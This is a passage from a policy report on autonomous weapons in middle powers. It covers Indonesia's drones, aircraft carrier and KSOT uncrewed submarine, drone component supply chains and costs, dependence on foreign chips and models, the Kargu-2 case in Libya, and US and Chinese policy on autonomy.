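Indonesia may fly some of the drones from an aircraft carrier, a retired Italian ship that it took over in September 2026 and renamed KRI Sriwijaya. Shephard Media's *Industrial teams prepare roadmap for Indonesia aircraft carrier transformation* says that the ship is unsuited to fixed-wing jets but can host drones, and the TB3 has already taken off from a short-decked Turkish ship. President Prabowo Subianto wants the carrier to hold helicopters and drones and has talked about using it to fight forest fires, according to Berita Harian's *Kapal induk ‘KRI Sriwijaya’ buka era baharu kuasa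 maritim Indonesia*. The Jakarta Post's editorial *Welcoming KRI Sriwijaya* (2026) warned that the ship could cost more than it is worth unless Indonesia spends heavily on crew, escorts and maintenance.

### A submarine without a crew

Indonesia's most ambitious home-built weapon is the KSOT, short for the Indonesian for "autonomous submarine". The state shipbuilder PT PAL has designed versions for surveillance, firing torpedoes and ramming a target with a warhead. The designs respond to requirements from the defence ministry and navy, according to Naval News' *PT PAL Indonesia Unveils Its Latest Autonomous Submarine Design* (2025).

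On 30 October 2025, a 15-metre prototype of Indonesia's KSOT submarine fired a lightweight torpedo off Surabaya from a tube mounted on its side. The vessel stayed partly above water for much of the test. Army Recognition's *Indonesia Validates KSOT Submarine’s Torpedo Launch to Watch Its Archipelago Waters* (2025) concluded that the test validated the launch command sequence and showed that the torpedo could separate safely, but neither result shows that the KSOT can find a ship.

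The defence minister, Sjafrie Sjamsoeddin, promised "AI-integrated torpedo targeting systems", according to Batam News Asia's *Indonesia's AI submarine KSOT fires first torpedo in historic test* (2025). The article also said that the submarines would soon get sensors allowing torpedoes to detect and pursue targets independently. As with North Korea's torpedo, that would make the weapon autonomous only if the torpedo, rather than a person, chose which ship to attack.

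This distinction is harder to maintain underwater than in the air. An operator can control the KSOT from up to 200 miles away by radio or satellite, according to Naval News' *PT PAL Unveils KSOT Autonomous Submarine Prototype for the First Time*. But Ade pointed out that a submarine must raise an antenna above the surface to communicate normally. When deep, it relies on very low frequency radio, which carries too little data for an operator to inspect a target. A submerged KSOT that finds a warship must therefore either come up and wait for approval, which risks giving away its position, or attack on its own. Ade wants a person in the loop for any attack version, though he described an AI-driven one as the next generation.

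The ministry wanted 30 KSOTs in service by 2026, but that schedule seems to have slipped badly. In June 2026 PT PAL's chief executive, Kaharuddin Djenod, said the ministry had ordered an undisclosed number for evaluation. Rahmat's *PT PAL secures contract for KSOT autonomous submarine* reports that these will be much larger than the prototype and carry eight torpedoes. On 2 December PT PAL was still testing how the KSOT manoeuvres, keeps its balance and dives, according to Republika's *Babak Baru Kekuatan TNI AL, RI Kembangkan Kapal Selam Tanpa Awak* (2026).

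### Cheaper drones and boats

Indonesian companies also make smaller weapons. In August 2026 the armed forces used a home-built one-way attack drone, the AKM KI-50, and an explosive uncrewed boat in an exercise in the Riau Islands (Jawa Pos' *Unjuk Kemampuan di Kepri, TNI Kerahkan Kapal Perang Hingga Drone Kamikaze* (2026)). Sjafrie said that the home-built "kamikaze drone" would soon enter service and counter smuggling across Indonesia's borders (Antara's *Indonesia to deploy homegrown "kamikaze drone", says minister* (2026)). A drone that attacks by crashing a warhead into its target is poorly suited to enforcing customs law, so he may have been giving a peaceful-sounding reason for a weapon that the forces wanted anyway.

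In November PT PAL demonstrated an attack boat called Berani Mati, roughly "dare to die". The armed forces commander, General Agus Subiyanto, said it had destroyed a target from a long distance. *Kala TNI AL Jajal Drone Canggih untuk Operasi Perang Modern* (Dewi, 2026) describes a bomb-dropping drone and a remotely controlled gun vehicle that the navy showed him nine days later.

| System | Status | Armed? | Can it select targets? |
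|---|---|---|---|
| Anka | 12 bought | Yes | No public sign of it |
| TB3 | Up to 60 agreed | Yes | No public sign of it |
| Akinci | Up to 9 agreed | Sold to Indonesia as a surveillance drone, but able to carry weapons | No public sign of it |
| Kizilelma | 12 due from 2028 | Yes | Described as autonomous, but nobody has said who will approve strikes |
| KSOT | Ordered for evaluation | Yes, in two of three versions | Promised for its torpedoes, not demonstrated |
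| KI-50 drone | Used in an exercise | Yes | Unknown |
| Attack boats | Demonstrated | Yes | Unknown |
| Gun vehicle | Demonstrated | Yes | No, a person controls it remotely |
| KRI Canopus's vehicles | In service | No | No |

The missing information matters most for the KI-50. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, warned that a treaty definition might cover the kind of loitering munitions that interest Indonesia. Whether it would cover the KI-50 depends on what the drone does after launch, which the ministry has not explained.

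Even less is public about the software that would connect all this. PT PAL has shown a truck-mounted command centre for the KSOT, and the air force received a long-range French radar in May 2026, but Indonesia has no well-documented counterpart to India's Akashteer. In August the defence ministry said it still needed to set common standards for communications and data.

### Money, industry and a missing plan

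The defence ministry received Rp 187.1 trillion ($10.5 billion) for 2026, and The Jakarta Post's *Military budget swells as roles expand to civilians* (2026) puts defence spending at less than 0.8% of GDP, well behind Singapore and Vietnam. The draft budget for 2027 gives the ministry only about 1% more, Rp 189 trillion, according to Shangbao Indonesia's *印尼2027年国家预算法案 国防部预算额仍居首位* (2026). But Okezone's *Anggaran Pertahanan Tembus Rp329,5 Triliun di RAPBN 2027, Naik Rp30 Triliun* (2026) reports that all spending classed as defence would rise 10%, to Rp 329.5 trillion. Neither figure separates out AI, so Indonesia has no equivalent of India's small AI budget line.

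A lot of the growth in spending goes on soldiers at home. By April 2026 the army had set up 155 "territorial development" battalions, which help with free meals, cooperatives and local building projects.

Indonesia's arms industry is weak for a country of its size. In 2022 the government grouped the main state companies, including PT PAL, into a holding company called DEFEND ID. The Atlas Institute (2026) says the holding company's results remain modest and that it depends heavily on state capital. Matthews, Maharani and colleagues, in *Indonesia’s defense acquisition strategy*, found that low spending forces Indonesia to rely on foreign loans and on deals in which it pays partly in goods. An Indonesian defence analyst quoted in Antara's *Indonesian Navy eyes underwater drones to boost maritime defense* (2026) thinks local companies lack the technology even for advanced underwater mapping,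 which is probably easier than hunting ships.

Indonesia does not seem to have published a military AI strategy either. In August 2026 the defence ministry announced eight steps for developing drones, of which the first was to write a roadmap and the fifth was to build a national "data and AI ecosystem" (Antara's *Defense Ministry maps out eight steps to expedite drone development* (2026)). In June a ministry spokesman had said that Indonesia had no dedicated attack-drone unit (Jawa Pos' *Kemhan Pamerkan Personel 3 Matra TNI dengan Kemampuan Kendali Drone Tempur*).

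Senior officers want to move faster. Former navy chief Marsetio called for a rapid overhaul of doctrine in The Jakarta Post's *Future warfare driven by AI, not battleships, former Navy chief Marsetio warns* (2026). After the Berani Mati demonstration, Agus pointed to the uncrewed weapons used in Iran and Ukraine and said that Indonesia must soon write a doctrine for present-day war, according to Jawa Pos' *Latihan Operasi Amfibi di Tanjung Pasir*. Like the South Korean planners, he was reacting to wars abroad, but Indonesia has no neighbour that poses a threat like North Korea's.

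### Wyatt's prediction

Before most of these weapons existed, the Australian researcher Austin Wyatt compared Indonesia with Singapore in his thesis, *Exploring the disruptive impact of lethal autonomous weapon system diffusion* (2020). He used the political scientist Michael Horowitz's Adoption Capacity Theory, which holds that the spread of a new kind of weapon depends on whether states can pay for it and whether their armed forces can reorganise to use it. Wyatt expected autonomous weapons to have a "levelling effect", narrowing the gap between middle powers and stronger states. In the book that grew out of the thesis, he argued that they would spread more widely than earlier military innovations because they need fewer resources.

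A review published by Air University, the US Air Force's education centre, disputed Wyatt's point about cost. It argued that autonomy itself may be cheap, but the long-range aircraft and ships that Indonesia or Singapore would need to affect regional security are expensive. Indonesia's purchases support this objection. It paid $25 million for each Anka, and needed a foreign supplier and several years to acquire them. The KI-50 and the attack boats fit Wyatt's argument better, but nobody has shown that they are autonomous.

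Horowitz predicted that autonomous weapons would spread widely, but so far interest in them has spread more than the weapons themselves. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *ASEAN Bulletin Issue 5* reports that Indonesia has signalled interest in acquiring autonomous weapons, while richer Singapore unveiled a decision-support system at a 2024 exercise. Horowitz's second condition, the ability to reorganise, looks like Indonesia's larger problem. It can buy a drone quickly, but in late 2026 it still had no roadmap, dedicated unit or doctrine for autonomous weapons.

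### Low threat, or autonomy by the back door?

Indonesia's slow progress could mean that states without a dangerous neighbour don't much want autonomous weapons, but a lack of money and skill would also explain it. The small defence budget and the battalions that help with school meals fit the first explanation. So does joining Turkey's drone programmes partly to build an aerospace industry, since a frightened state would put getting the weapons first. But a richer Indonesia with the same neighbours might have had its 30 submarines by now, so this case is not enough to conclude that low threat is the cause.

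Alternatively, autonomy may arrive with equipment Indonesia buys for other reasons. It wants drones to watch fishing boats, save fuel, fight fires and create skilled jobs, and the aircraft that do this have more and more automatic functions. If Baykar supplied an update that let the Kizilelma choose targets, Indonesia would own an autonomous weapon without having decided to develop one. These purchases therefore seem to me poor evidence that Jakarta has deliberately chosen to pursue autonomous weapons.

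The KSOT fits neither reading well, because torpedoes do not save fuel and the ministry asked for a weapon. Djenod, quoted by Rahmat in *Special Report*, said that Indonesia cannot outspend better-funded adversaries, which have been adding modern submarines and warships. He probably had China in mind, at least partly. So Indonesia does feel some threat, but from ordinary ships that would still be there if their owners renounced autonomous weapons.

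Djenod also called the KSOT a personal project. He had built underwater prototypes at his own company before he ran PT PAL, where the ministry and Prabowo backed him. He argued that better chips and sensors had made it necessary to develop weapons without "humans inside them". This means the submarine has no crew, but Indonesia has not announced whether a human ashore will still choose its targets.

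## Can these states build such weapons without American or Chinese technology?

India, Indonesia and the two Koreas could probably all make a small drone that steers itself into a target, because much of the software is free and a suitable processor costs about $18. Making millions of them would be much harder without Chinese magnets, battery cells and camera sensors. Command software that uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, depends more on American chips and cloud services, but munitions can recognise targets without such models.

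### What goes into a cheap drone

Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, which makes more of these drones than any of the four states. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. In a field outside Kyiv, the pilot selected an old car as the target and let go of the control stick, and a computer on the drone flew it to the car. The computer takes over for the last 500 metres, where jamming would otherwise often break the pilot's link. The drone's developer, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, previously sold phone-connected pet cameras. Dozens of Ukrainian units use this model.

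Ukrainian companies make some parts of such drones and import others. The figures below come from Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues, who interviewed component makers, drone makers and military workshops in late 2025. The shares are manufacturers' own estimates.

| Part | Ukrainian share | Ukrainian price compared with imports | Main foreign input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe | 85% | About the same | Carbon fibre, mostly Chinese |
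| Flight electronics | 25% | The same, or up to 30% more | Circuit boards, mostly Chinese; chips made mainly in China or Taiwan |
| Thermal camera | 14% | Up to 20% more | Chinese or European sensors and lenses |
| Daylight camera | Almost none | Not given | The whole camera |
| Motors | 12% | Not given | Magnets and bearings, nearly all Chinese |
| Battery pack | Not given | About the same | Cells, mostly Chinese |

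That leaves the warhead and the guidance module. All four states have munitions industries, so none of them needs a superpower for the warhead. The guidance module contains the small processor and the recognition software, and estimates of its price differ. Defence Matters reports that an FPV drone with the same module as the Lupynis sells for 18,500 hryvnia, about $450. The makers say the module adds about 10% to the cost and produces two to four times as many hits, but they have published no independent tests. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* puts the module alone at about $100, which is well over 10% of the cost of a $450 drone.

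Auterion, an American software company, sells a much more expensive kit. It is equipping 50,000 Ukrainian Shrike drones under a $100 million contract that Germany reportedly funded, according to Assodigitale's *Ucraina, accordo da 100 milioni per dotare 50.000 droni di IA* (2026). The kit runs on the $18 chip but raises the price of a Shrike from $400 to about $2,000.

Whether guidance saves money depends on how many more drones hit. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on interviews with officials and manufacturers, says that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At 15%, a $400 drone flown by hand costs about $2,700 per hit. At 75%, a $450 drone with the Ukrainian module costs $600 per hit, but a $2,000 Shrike also costs about $2,700. The Shrike would still save pilots' time, but it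 would cost more per hit than the hand-flown drone if the real improvement is smaller than people in the industry say.

### Free software and scarce footage

Most of the algorithms that guide Ukrainian drones through the final approach come from free, open-source models, Breaking Defense reported in 2025. Developers adapt them into small models that recognise a few kinds of object and run on cheap chips. An analyst says in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that it makes no sense to put anything expensive on a drone that flies once. Tight American controls on advanced AI chips therefore have little effect on this kind of weapon.

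Good training footage is harder to get than software. Ukraine's defence ministry, with help from volunteers and companies, has labelled a large collection of drone video that shows Russian equipment in different seasons and resolutions. It lets approved developers train their models on parts of it, and keeps a separate set for testing that shows tanks under camouflage, in bushes or behind anti-drone nets. India has only four days of drone warfare with Pakistan to draw on, and Indonesia has none. North Korea has footage from Kursk, but most of the vehicles in it are not ones it would face in the South. An army can film exercises or generate artificial images instead, but software trained on these will probably make more mistakes in a real war.

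The Lupynis has terminal guidance but is not an autonomous weapon, because its pilot chooses the target. An autonomous version that attacked the first tank it recognised could use the same camera and processor. Azhnyuk told NPR that the same family of tools can choose a target, and that drones might make such decisions some years from now. In March 2025 CSIS found that the technology was not yet good enough to find, select and attack targets by itself, partly because it handled camouflaged and fast-moving targets poorly. A year later, KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) still described battlefield AI as mainly human-in-the-loop. Ukraine has therefore shown that a middle power can supply itself with all the hardware for a cheap autonomous weapon, but not yet that the weapon would work well.

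### Millions of drones and a few Chinese parts

In February 2022 Ukraine had about 3,000 drones, nearly all of them imported whole from China, according to an analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*. By January 2026 more than 160 companies could together make over 8 million FPV drones a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). Savchii and colleagues put actual output lower, at more than 200,000 a month in 2025, or about 2.4 million a year. A deputy minister quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Millions of drones a year* (2026) planned more than 7 million drones of all kinds for 2026.

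Few of the early drones had any AI. In 2024, Ukraine's armed forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones the country made that year. There seems to be no comparable figure for 2026, though Auterion's contract alone covers five times as many as those 10,000. Auterion and SkyFall, the Shrike's maker, also plan to build drones together in Germany, Singsit reported in November (*Auterion and SkyFall plan German drone factory for Ukraine*, 2026).

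Ukraine has reduced its dependence on Chinese drone parts but not ended it. Nearly 90% of its imported drone parts came directly from China at the start of 2024, and 28% in the first eight months of 2026, according to customs data in AP's *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* The real fall is probably smaller, since many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China. China has tightened its export controls several times since 2023, and Ukrainian companies now often buy through intermediaries in other countries, which costs more and takes longer. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research centre, has described prices tripling overnight and production lines stopping for lack of parts worth pennies.

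An executive at a large Ukrainian manufacturer told AP that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60% and cut production by a similar amount. Thermal cameras are among the hardest parts to replace. Europe makes about 600,000 thermal sensors a year, and a camera maker estimates that Ukraine needs 4 million.

The fewer drones these four states want, the more easily they can build them without China. South Korea plans to buy 20,000 expendable drones, which would need only about 3% of Europe's annual output of sensors even if every one carried a thermal camera. India's two Nagastra orders total 930 drones. At that scale a government can pay 60% more to avoid China altogether, provided European armies don't buy all the sensors. But if India tried to build the five million drones that the retired Indian general wants by 2028, it would face the same shortage as Ukraine.

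South Korea has the strongest industry of the four and already makes battery cells and chips. But Ahn's promise to use only Korean components will be hard to keep for motors, because South Korea depends on Chinese magnets. Savchii and colleagues found that the European Union and the United States still depend on them too. A motor built in Korea with Chinese magnets might count as Korean in a tender, but China could still stop its production by withholding the magnets.

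### Command software and other people's computers

Decision-support software needs far more computing power when it uses a large language model to read reports, answer officers' questions or propose targets. Such models run on specialised processors called GPUs, usually in a data centre. Gupta (2026) writes in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that 90% of India's AI computing runs on American servers, using chips made in Taiwan and models developed in Silicon Valley. India's government programme has more than 38,000 GPUs, all foreign. South Korea has committed $75 billion to an AI industry of its own, but its project to train Korean models uses chips from Nvidia, an American company.

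Gupta worries that a supplier, or its government, could withdraw the service during a war or secretly degrade it, for example by slowing the responses or providing an older model. She gives no example of secret degradation. But a dispute in early 2026 made withdrawal easier to imagine. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, wanted to restrict their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The US defence department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A foreign army could lose access because the American government ordered it or because the company objected to what the army was doing, and the army would have no comparable right to sue.

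The 90% figure covers all AI computing in India, most of it civilian, so it probably overstates the armed forces' dependence. Mondaq reports that in March 2026 the Indian company Sarvam launched a system for companies and the armed forces that runs on the customer's own machines without an internet connection. The army has also set up a laboratory with another Indian developer. A parliamentary committee cited in the same article said that DRDO and state-owned arms companies are researching lethal autonomous weapons, and that India needs language models trained on classified data. The committee also warned about India's reliance on imported GPUs.

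Open-weight models reduce the dependence further. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the models. An army running a copy on its own computers does not need the developer's permission to keep using it, and nobody can slow it down from abroad. A server with a handful of GPUs can run a capable model for a headquarters, so even an army with few chips could use one. North Korea could run a downloaded model too, if it could get the chips past sanctions.

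The army would still need foreign chips, and it could not replace broken ones if deliveries stopped. It would also depend on the developer for new versions of the software, unless it could train its own. A cutoff would therefore weaken the army gradually. The software would still work on the first day of a war, but after two or three years it might be far behind a rival's.

### India's Rafales and what a buyer cannot see

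India bought Rafale fighters from France without gaining control of their software. France withheld the source code (the version of a program that engineers can read and change) for the radar, the mission computer and the electronic warfare system. Gupta quotes Indian analysts who called the result a fighter "without its brain". She writes that without the code, India needs French authorisation for any substantial modification, including adding its own weapons.

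India is now negotiating for 114 more Rafales. In the summer of 2026, France submitted a proposal to make 94 of them in India (ANI's *France Submits 114 Rafale Jet Proposal to India*, 2026). That spring, Indian officials had reportedly threatened to walk away unless they received the Interface Control Document, which defines how the aircraft's weapons, sensors and other systems communicate (Zee News' *‘No software control, no deal’*). The two countries may compromise on interfaces that would let India connect its own weapons without seeing the underlying code, an arrangement the United Arab Emirates has already accepted (The Wire's *France Will Not Transfer Source Codes for Rafale*). In November, Indian Defense News' *Safran To Retain Critical M88 Engine Technology* (2026) reported that India should get the interfaces but found no sign that it would get the source code. The two sides had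 not yet signed a contract. France would still have authority over changes to the design.

An interface is enough to connect an Indian missile to a French radar, but it does not show why the radar's software classified one blip as a fighter and another as an airliner. This would be a worse problem for the buyer of an autonomous munition, because nobody would check the software's decision before the munition attacked. The buyer would not know which images the software was trained on, what confidence level it requires before attacking, or what it does after losing its communications link.

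Software trained on the war in Ukraine would be good at finding Russian tanks, but India's army mostly drives Russian-designed tanks, the T-72 and the T-90. A seller could retrain the software to tell Indian tanks from Pakistani ones, but an Indian officer could check the result only by testing it, and tests cover a small fraction of the situations that arise in a war. Even with the source code, the officer could not be sure the software could tell the tanks apart, because its behaviour depends mostly on its weights and training data.

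The United States and China have no part in this dispute. A middle power that avoids American and Chinese technology may come to depend on France, Israel or Turkey instead.

### Horowitz's two conditions

According to adoption-capacity theory, a state with access to parts also needs money and the ability to change how its armed forces recruit, train and fight if it is to use those parts well. Horowitz developed the theory from earlier innovations in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, and Wyatt applied it to Indonesia. Under this theory, states look for substitutes, such as an ally's protection, when an innovation costs too much. Fewer states adopt an innovation that requires drastic reorganisation, and long-established armed forces may do worse with it than newcomers.

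Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a navy to reorganise, which is why few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing is cheap, but some terrorist groups with settled ways of working never took it up. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF objected that Horowitz measured a terrorist group's flexibility by its age, when its size would have been a better measure. Any forecast about armies has the same problem, because nobody can measure an army's ability to reorganise before it has tried.

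Drones with terminal guidance should spread widely by Horowitz's two conditions. They are cheap, and CSIS found that a soldier can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, much less time than it takes to learn to fly the whole attack by hand. Swarms and command software require more reorganisation, because the services have to share data in agreed formats and decide who may act on what the software finds.

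South Korea best meets both conditions, money and the ability to reorganise. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Artificial intelligence beyond the superpowers* notes that middle powers of its kind usually have more capital than labour, and South Korea's army is already forming units that use machines in place of missing conscripts. India has the money but reorganises slowly, judging by its paper records and delays in moving data. It should adopt a munition that works alone more easily than a network that connects everything. North Korea has little money, but its army rewrote its manuals after Kursk, so organisation may be less of an obstacle than the price of electronics.

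Indonesia's lack of a drone unit or doctrine suggests that its difficulty is reorganising its forces rather than finding the money. At $450 each, 100,000 drones would cost $45 million, less than the price of two of its Turkish Ankas. It could start with a small elite unit, which would take much less reorganisation than giving drones to every battalion.

### Sellers outside the two superpowers

A state that cannot build a weapon may be able to buy one from another middle power. In the 1980s, long before the present generation of AI, Israel developed the Harpy, a munition that recognises radar signals without a camera or an advanced chip. India and South Korea bought it, and so did China in the 1990s. The United States objected when Israel planned to upgrade China's Harpies, and Israel gave up the work in 2005. Washington could therefore stop an Israeli sale it disliked, at least when the buyer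 was China, but by then China had had the munitions for years.

Turkish companies are Indonesia's main suppliers of armed drones. They also sell to states that might not get permission to buy American ones, though the Turkish aircraft contain imported parts.

Iran mainly contributes a cheap drone design that other countries copy. A Shahed attack drone costs roughly $20,000 to $50,000, according to Mondaq, and Iran fired thousands of its drones across the Persian Gulf in 2026. Russia and the United States make their own versions, and North Korean workers have learned to make the Russian one. The basic Shahed only flies to preset coordinates, but its makers can add cameras and software. Despite sanctions, Ukrainian investigators found Chinese, Taiwanese and American components in the newest jet-powered Russian models (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese,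 Taiwanese, U.S. components*, 2026).

South Korea sells weapons as well as building them. India makes a Korean howitzer under licence. Indonesia bought three Korean submarines, and PT PAL, the company behind the KSOT, assembled the third in Surabaya. These are crewed weapons, but South Korea already teaches its customers to build submarines, so it would have the contacts to sell them target-recognition software later.

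### What happened to the Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people concerns a Turkish munition, the Kargu-2. In March 2021, a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya described fighting in 2020, when forces loyal to General Khalifa Haftar were retreating from Tripoli. It wrote that combat drones, or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating soldiers. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) quotes the sentence and identifies the Kargu-2's manufacturer as STM, a state-owned Turkish company.

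The panel wrote "or", so piloted drones might have carried out every attack. "Remotely" could also describe a weapon with an operator. The panel added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, according to a news report kept by the AI Incident Database. That claim about how the weapons were set up is more specific than a sales brochure, but the panel gave no mission log or other evidence of who or what had selected a particular target.

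Its report also does not establish whether anyone died (The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*). Investigators found the remains of a Kargu-2 in Libya, but it is unclear who launched the drones (Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*). Headlines about the first killing by an autonomous robot went well beyond this evidence.

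STM had advertised the Kargu-2 with software that classified objects to select and engage targets. After the UN report, it denied that the weapon could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. As with South Korea's SGR-A1, the company may have changed the weapon or only its description of it. The wreckage proves that a Turkish munition marketed with these functions had reached the war in Libya, which was under a UN arms embargo, by 2020, even if it never attacked autonomously there.

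### What a superpower could still deny

If China stopped selling magnets, battery cells, thermal sensors and circuit boards, and also kept them from being resold through other countries, a middle power would pay much more for each drone and make far fewer. India is the most exposed because it might have to fight China, which controls much of the world's supply of these parts. India could stockpile them in peacetime, but electronics go out of date quickly when designs change every few months.

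Neither the United States nor China could reliably stop these states from getting a few thousand guided drones or a radar-hunting munition. The software is free and already on computers all over the world, the chips are ordinary, and other countries sell both parts and finished weapons. Sanctions would delay North Korea more than the others, because it has less money for smugglers and middlemen.

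The United States could deny these states the newest GPUs, cloud computing and updated models, which would mostly affect command software. It could also deny them satellite services. Gupta recalls that in 2022 Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian ships lost their connection and washed ashore because Starlink, the American satellite internet network, was not active there. In 2026 the American company Planet Labs withheld satellite images of Iran and the surrounding area at the White House's request. A state without such services would find it harder to locate distant targets and steer drones towards them. But a munition that searches for its own target depends less on a satellite link, so an American cutoff could give the state one more reason to build autonomous weapons.

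## Would they hold back if the United States and China did?

The United States and China have accepted a few limits on autonomous weapons, but both are still building them. If both stopped, India would still face Pakistan, each Korea would still face the other, and South Korea would still be short of soldiers. Chinese restraint could lead India to hold back somewhat, mainly if it also led Pakistan to do so. American restraint would matter most in South Korea, where it might lead the government to build more.

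### What the United States allows

The Pentagon has a procedure for approving autonomous weapons but no ban on them. It issued the procedure, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, so choosing a search area and a type of target might count as appropriate. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field it. The Pentagon exempts from this review supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. A munition like Israel's Harpy would need the full review, but the directive would allow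 the officials to approve it.

President Donald Trump wants approvals to go faster. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year. It also ordered officials to ensure that no company can switch off or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on. Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that the United States might lose the use of bases abroad after such an accident.

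The deadline passed in early September. Three weeks later the Pentagon had still not published a new version, according to Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 'AI 무기 안전장치'…유엔 자율무기 규제 '후퇴' 논란*, citing the Washington Post, and none seems to have appeared since. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, though officials may already be following another.

The Pentagon also has non-binding guidelines on responsible AI, which its staff do not always follow. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey in which Congress's auditors questioned officials on ten of the more than 300 military AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten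 posts.

American planners cite their rivals' progress as a reason to move further towards autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a warning from the armed forces' targeting manual, which they revised in April 2026, that the speed of war and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true, since the manual describes a possible future. But a government that expects to need full autonomy because others will have it reasons much like a player in the assurance game who doubts the other's restraint.

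The Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them, about three times as much as before, according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). That is more than three-quarters of India's defence budget. Much of the money would presumably pay for jammers, interceptors and remotely piloted drones, so the total does not measure spending on autonomous weapons.

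On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under an officer of four-star rank, the highest in the American forces today. The command is meant to spread autonomous and robotic equipment across all the services (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to propose a commander to Trump by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October.

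The command may not survive Congress in that form. Trump can create it himself, but the Senate must confirm the commander, and the budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need a new law, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts in the House of Representatives in December. Work on the weapons would continue without the headquarters, because the army has separate orders to speed up autonomous artillery and combat vehicles so that it can field them by fiscal year 2028.

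### What China would ban

In 2018 China called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. Some analysts saw this as a stalling tactic, according to *Beyond the 'Lethal' in lethal autonomous weapons* (Ray, 2018), a paper for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. A ban only on use would let a state design, test and perhaps stockpile the weapons. Its rivals would have to trust its promise never to use them, and in the assurance game that promise would do little to raise their confidence.

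China also defines the weapons it would ban very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five characteristics of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

- It is lethal.
- No person intervenes or has any control during the whole of its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills or injures indiscriminately.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

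China seems to mean that a weapon must have all five characteristics to meet its definition. A munition that hunts for radars would fall outside the ban if its operator could abort the attack, or if its software did not change in flight. None of the weapons that India, the two Koreas and Indonesia are known to be developing clearly meets the definition. China could therefore ban everything it calls unacceptable without giving up any weapon that worries India.

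The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* notes that Chinese diplomats emphasise human control. But China does not publish detailed procedures for checking whether a new weapon is lawful, so outsiders have no Chinese equivalent of US Directive 3000.09 to examine.

Chinese engineers are training software to coordinate flying drones with four-legged "robot wolves", and in 2025 the state arms company Norinco showed an autonomous combat vehicle that runs on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) describe these projects in *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, a student report from the University of Pennsylvania, and caution that nobody can say with confidence how mature China's systems are. They take that caution from a 2020 Brookings study, so it is weak evidence about the present.

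American officials were more impressed. After studying a Chinese military parade in September 2025, they concluded that China and Russia had moved ahead in drones and autonomous systems, and urged American companies to speed up production, according to Harici's *Pentagon warns China and Russia lead US in autonomous weapons development*, a Turkish account of a New York Times report. Their response suggests that each superpower's programme helps drive the other's, and that neither is likely to stop alone.

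### A promise about nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did agree on one limit when they met in Lima in November 2024, affirming that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covered only nuclear weapons, though Grantland and colleagues describe it as an agreement about autonomous weapons.

The statement still seems to stand, since neither government has publicly withdrawn it, but it never had legal force or a means of verification. The American rules behind it have changed. Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security (NSM-25) came with guidance that barred agencies from using AI to remove people from decisions critical to a nuclear launch. Trump's June 2026 order cancelled the memorandum and its associated guidance, and the public text of the new order does not mention nuclear weapons. The rule may remain in the order's classified annex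 or elsewhere in American law and policy.

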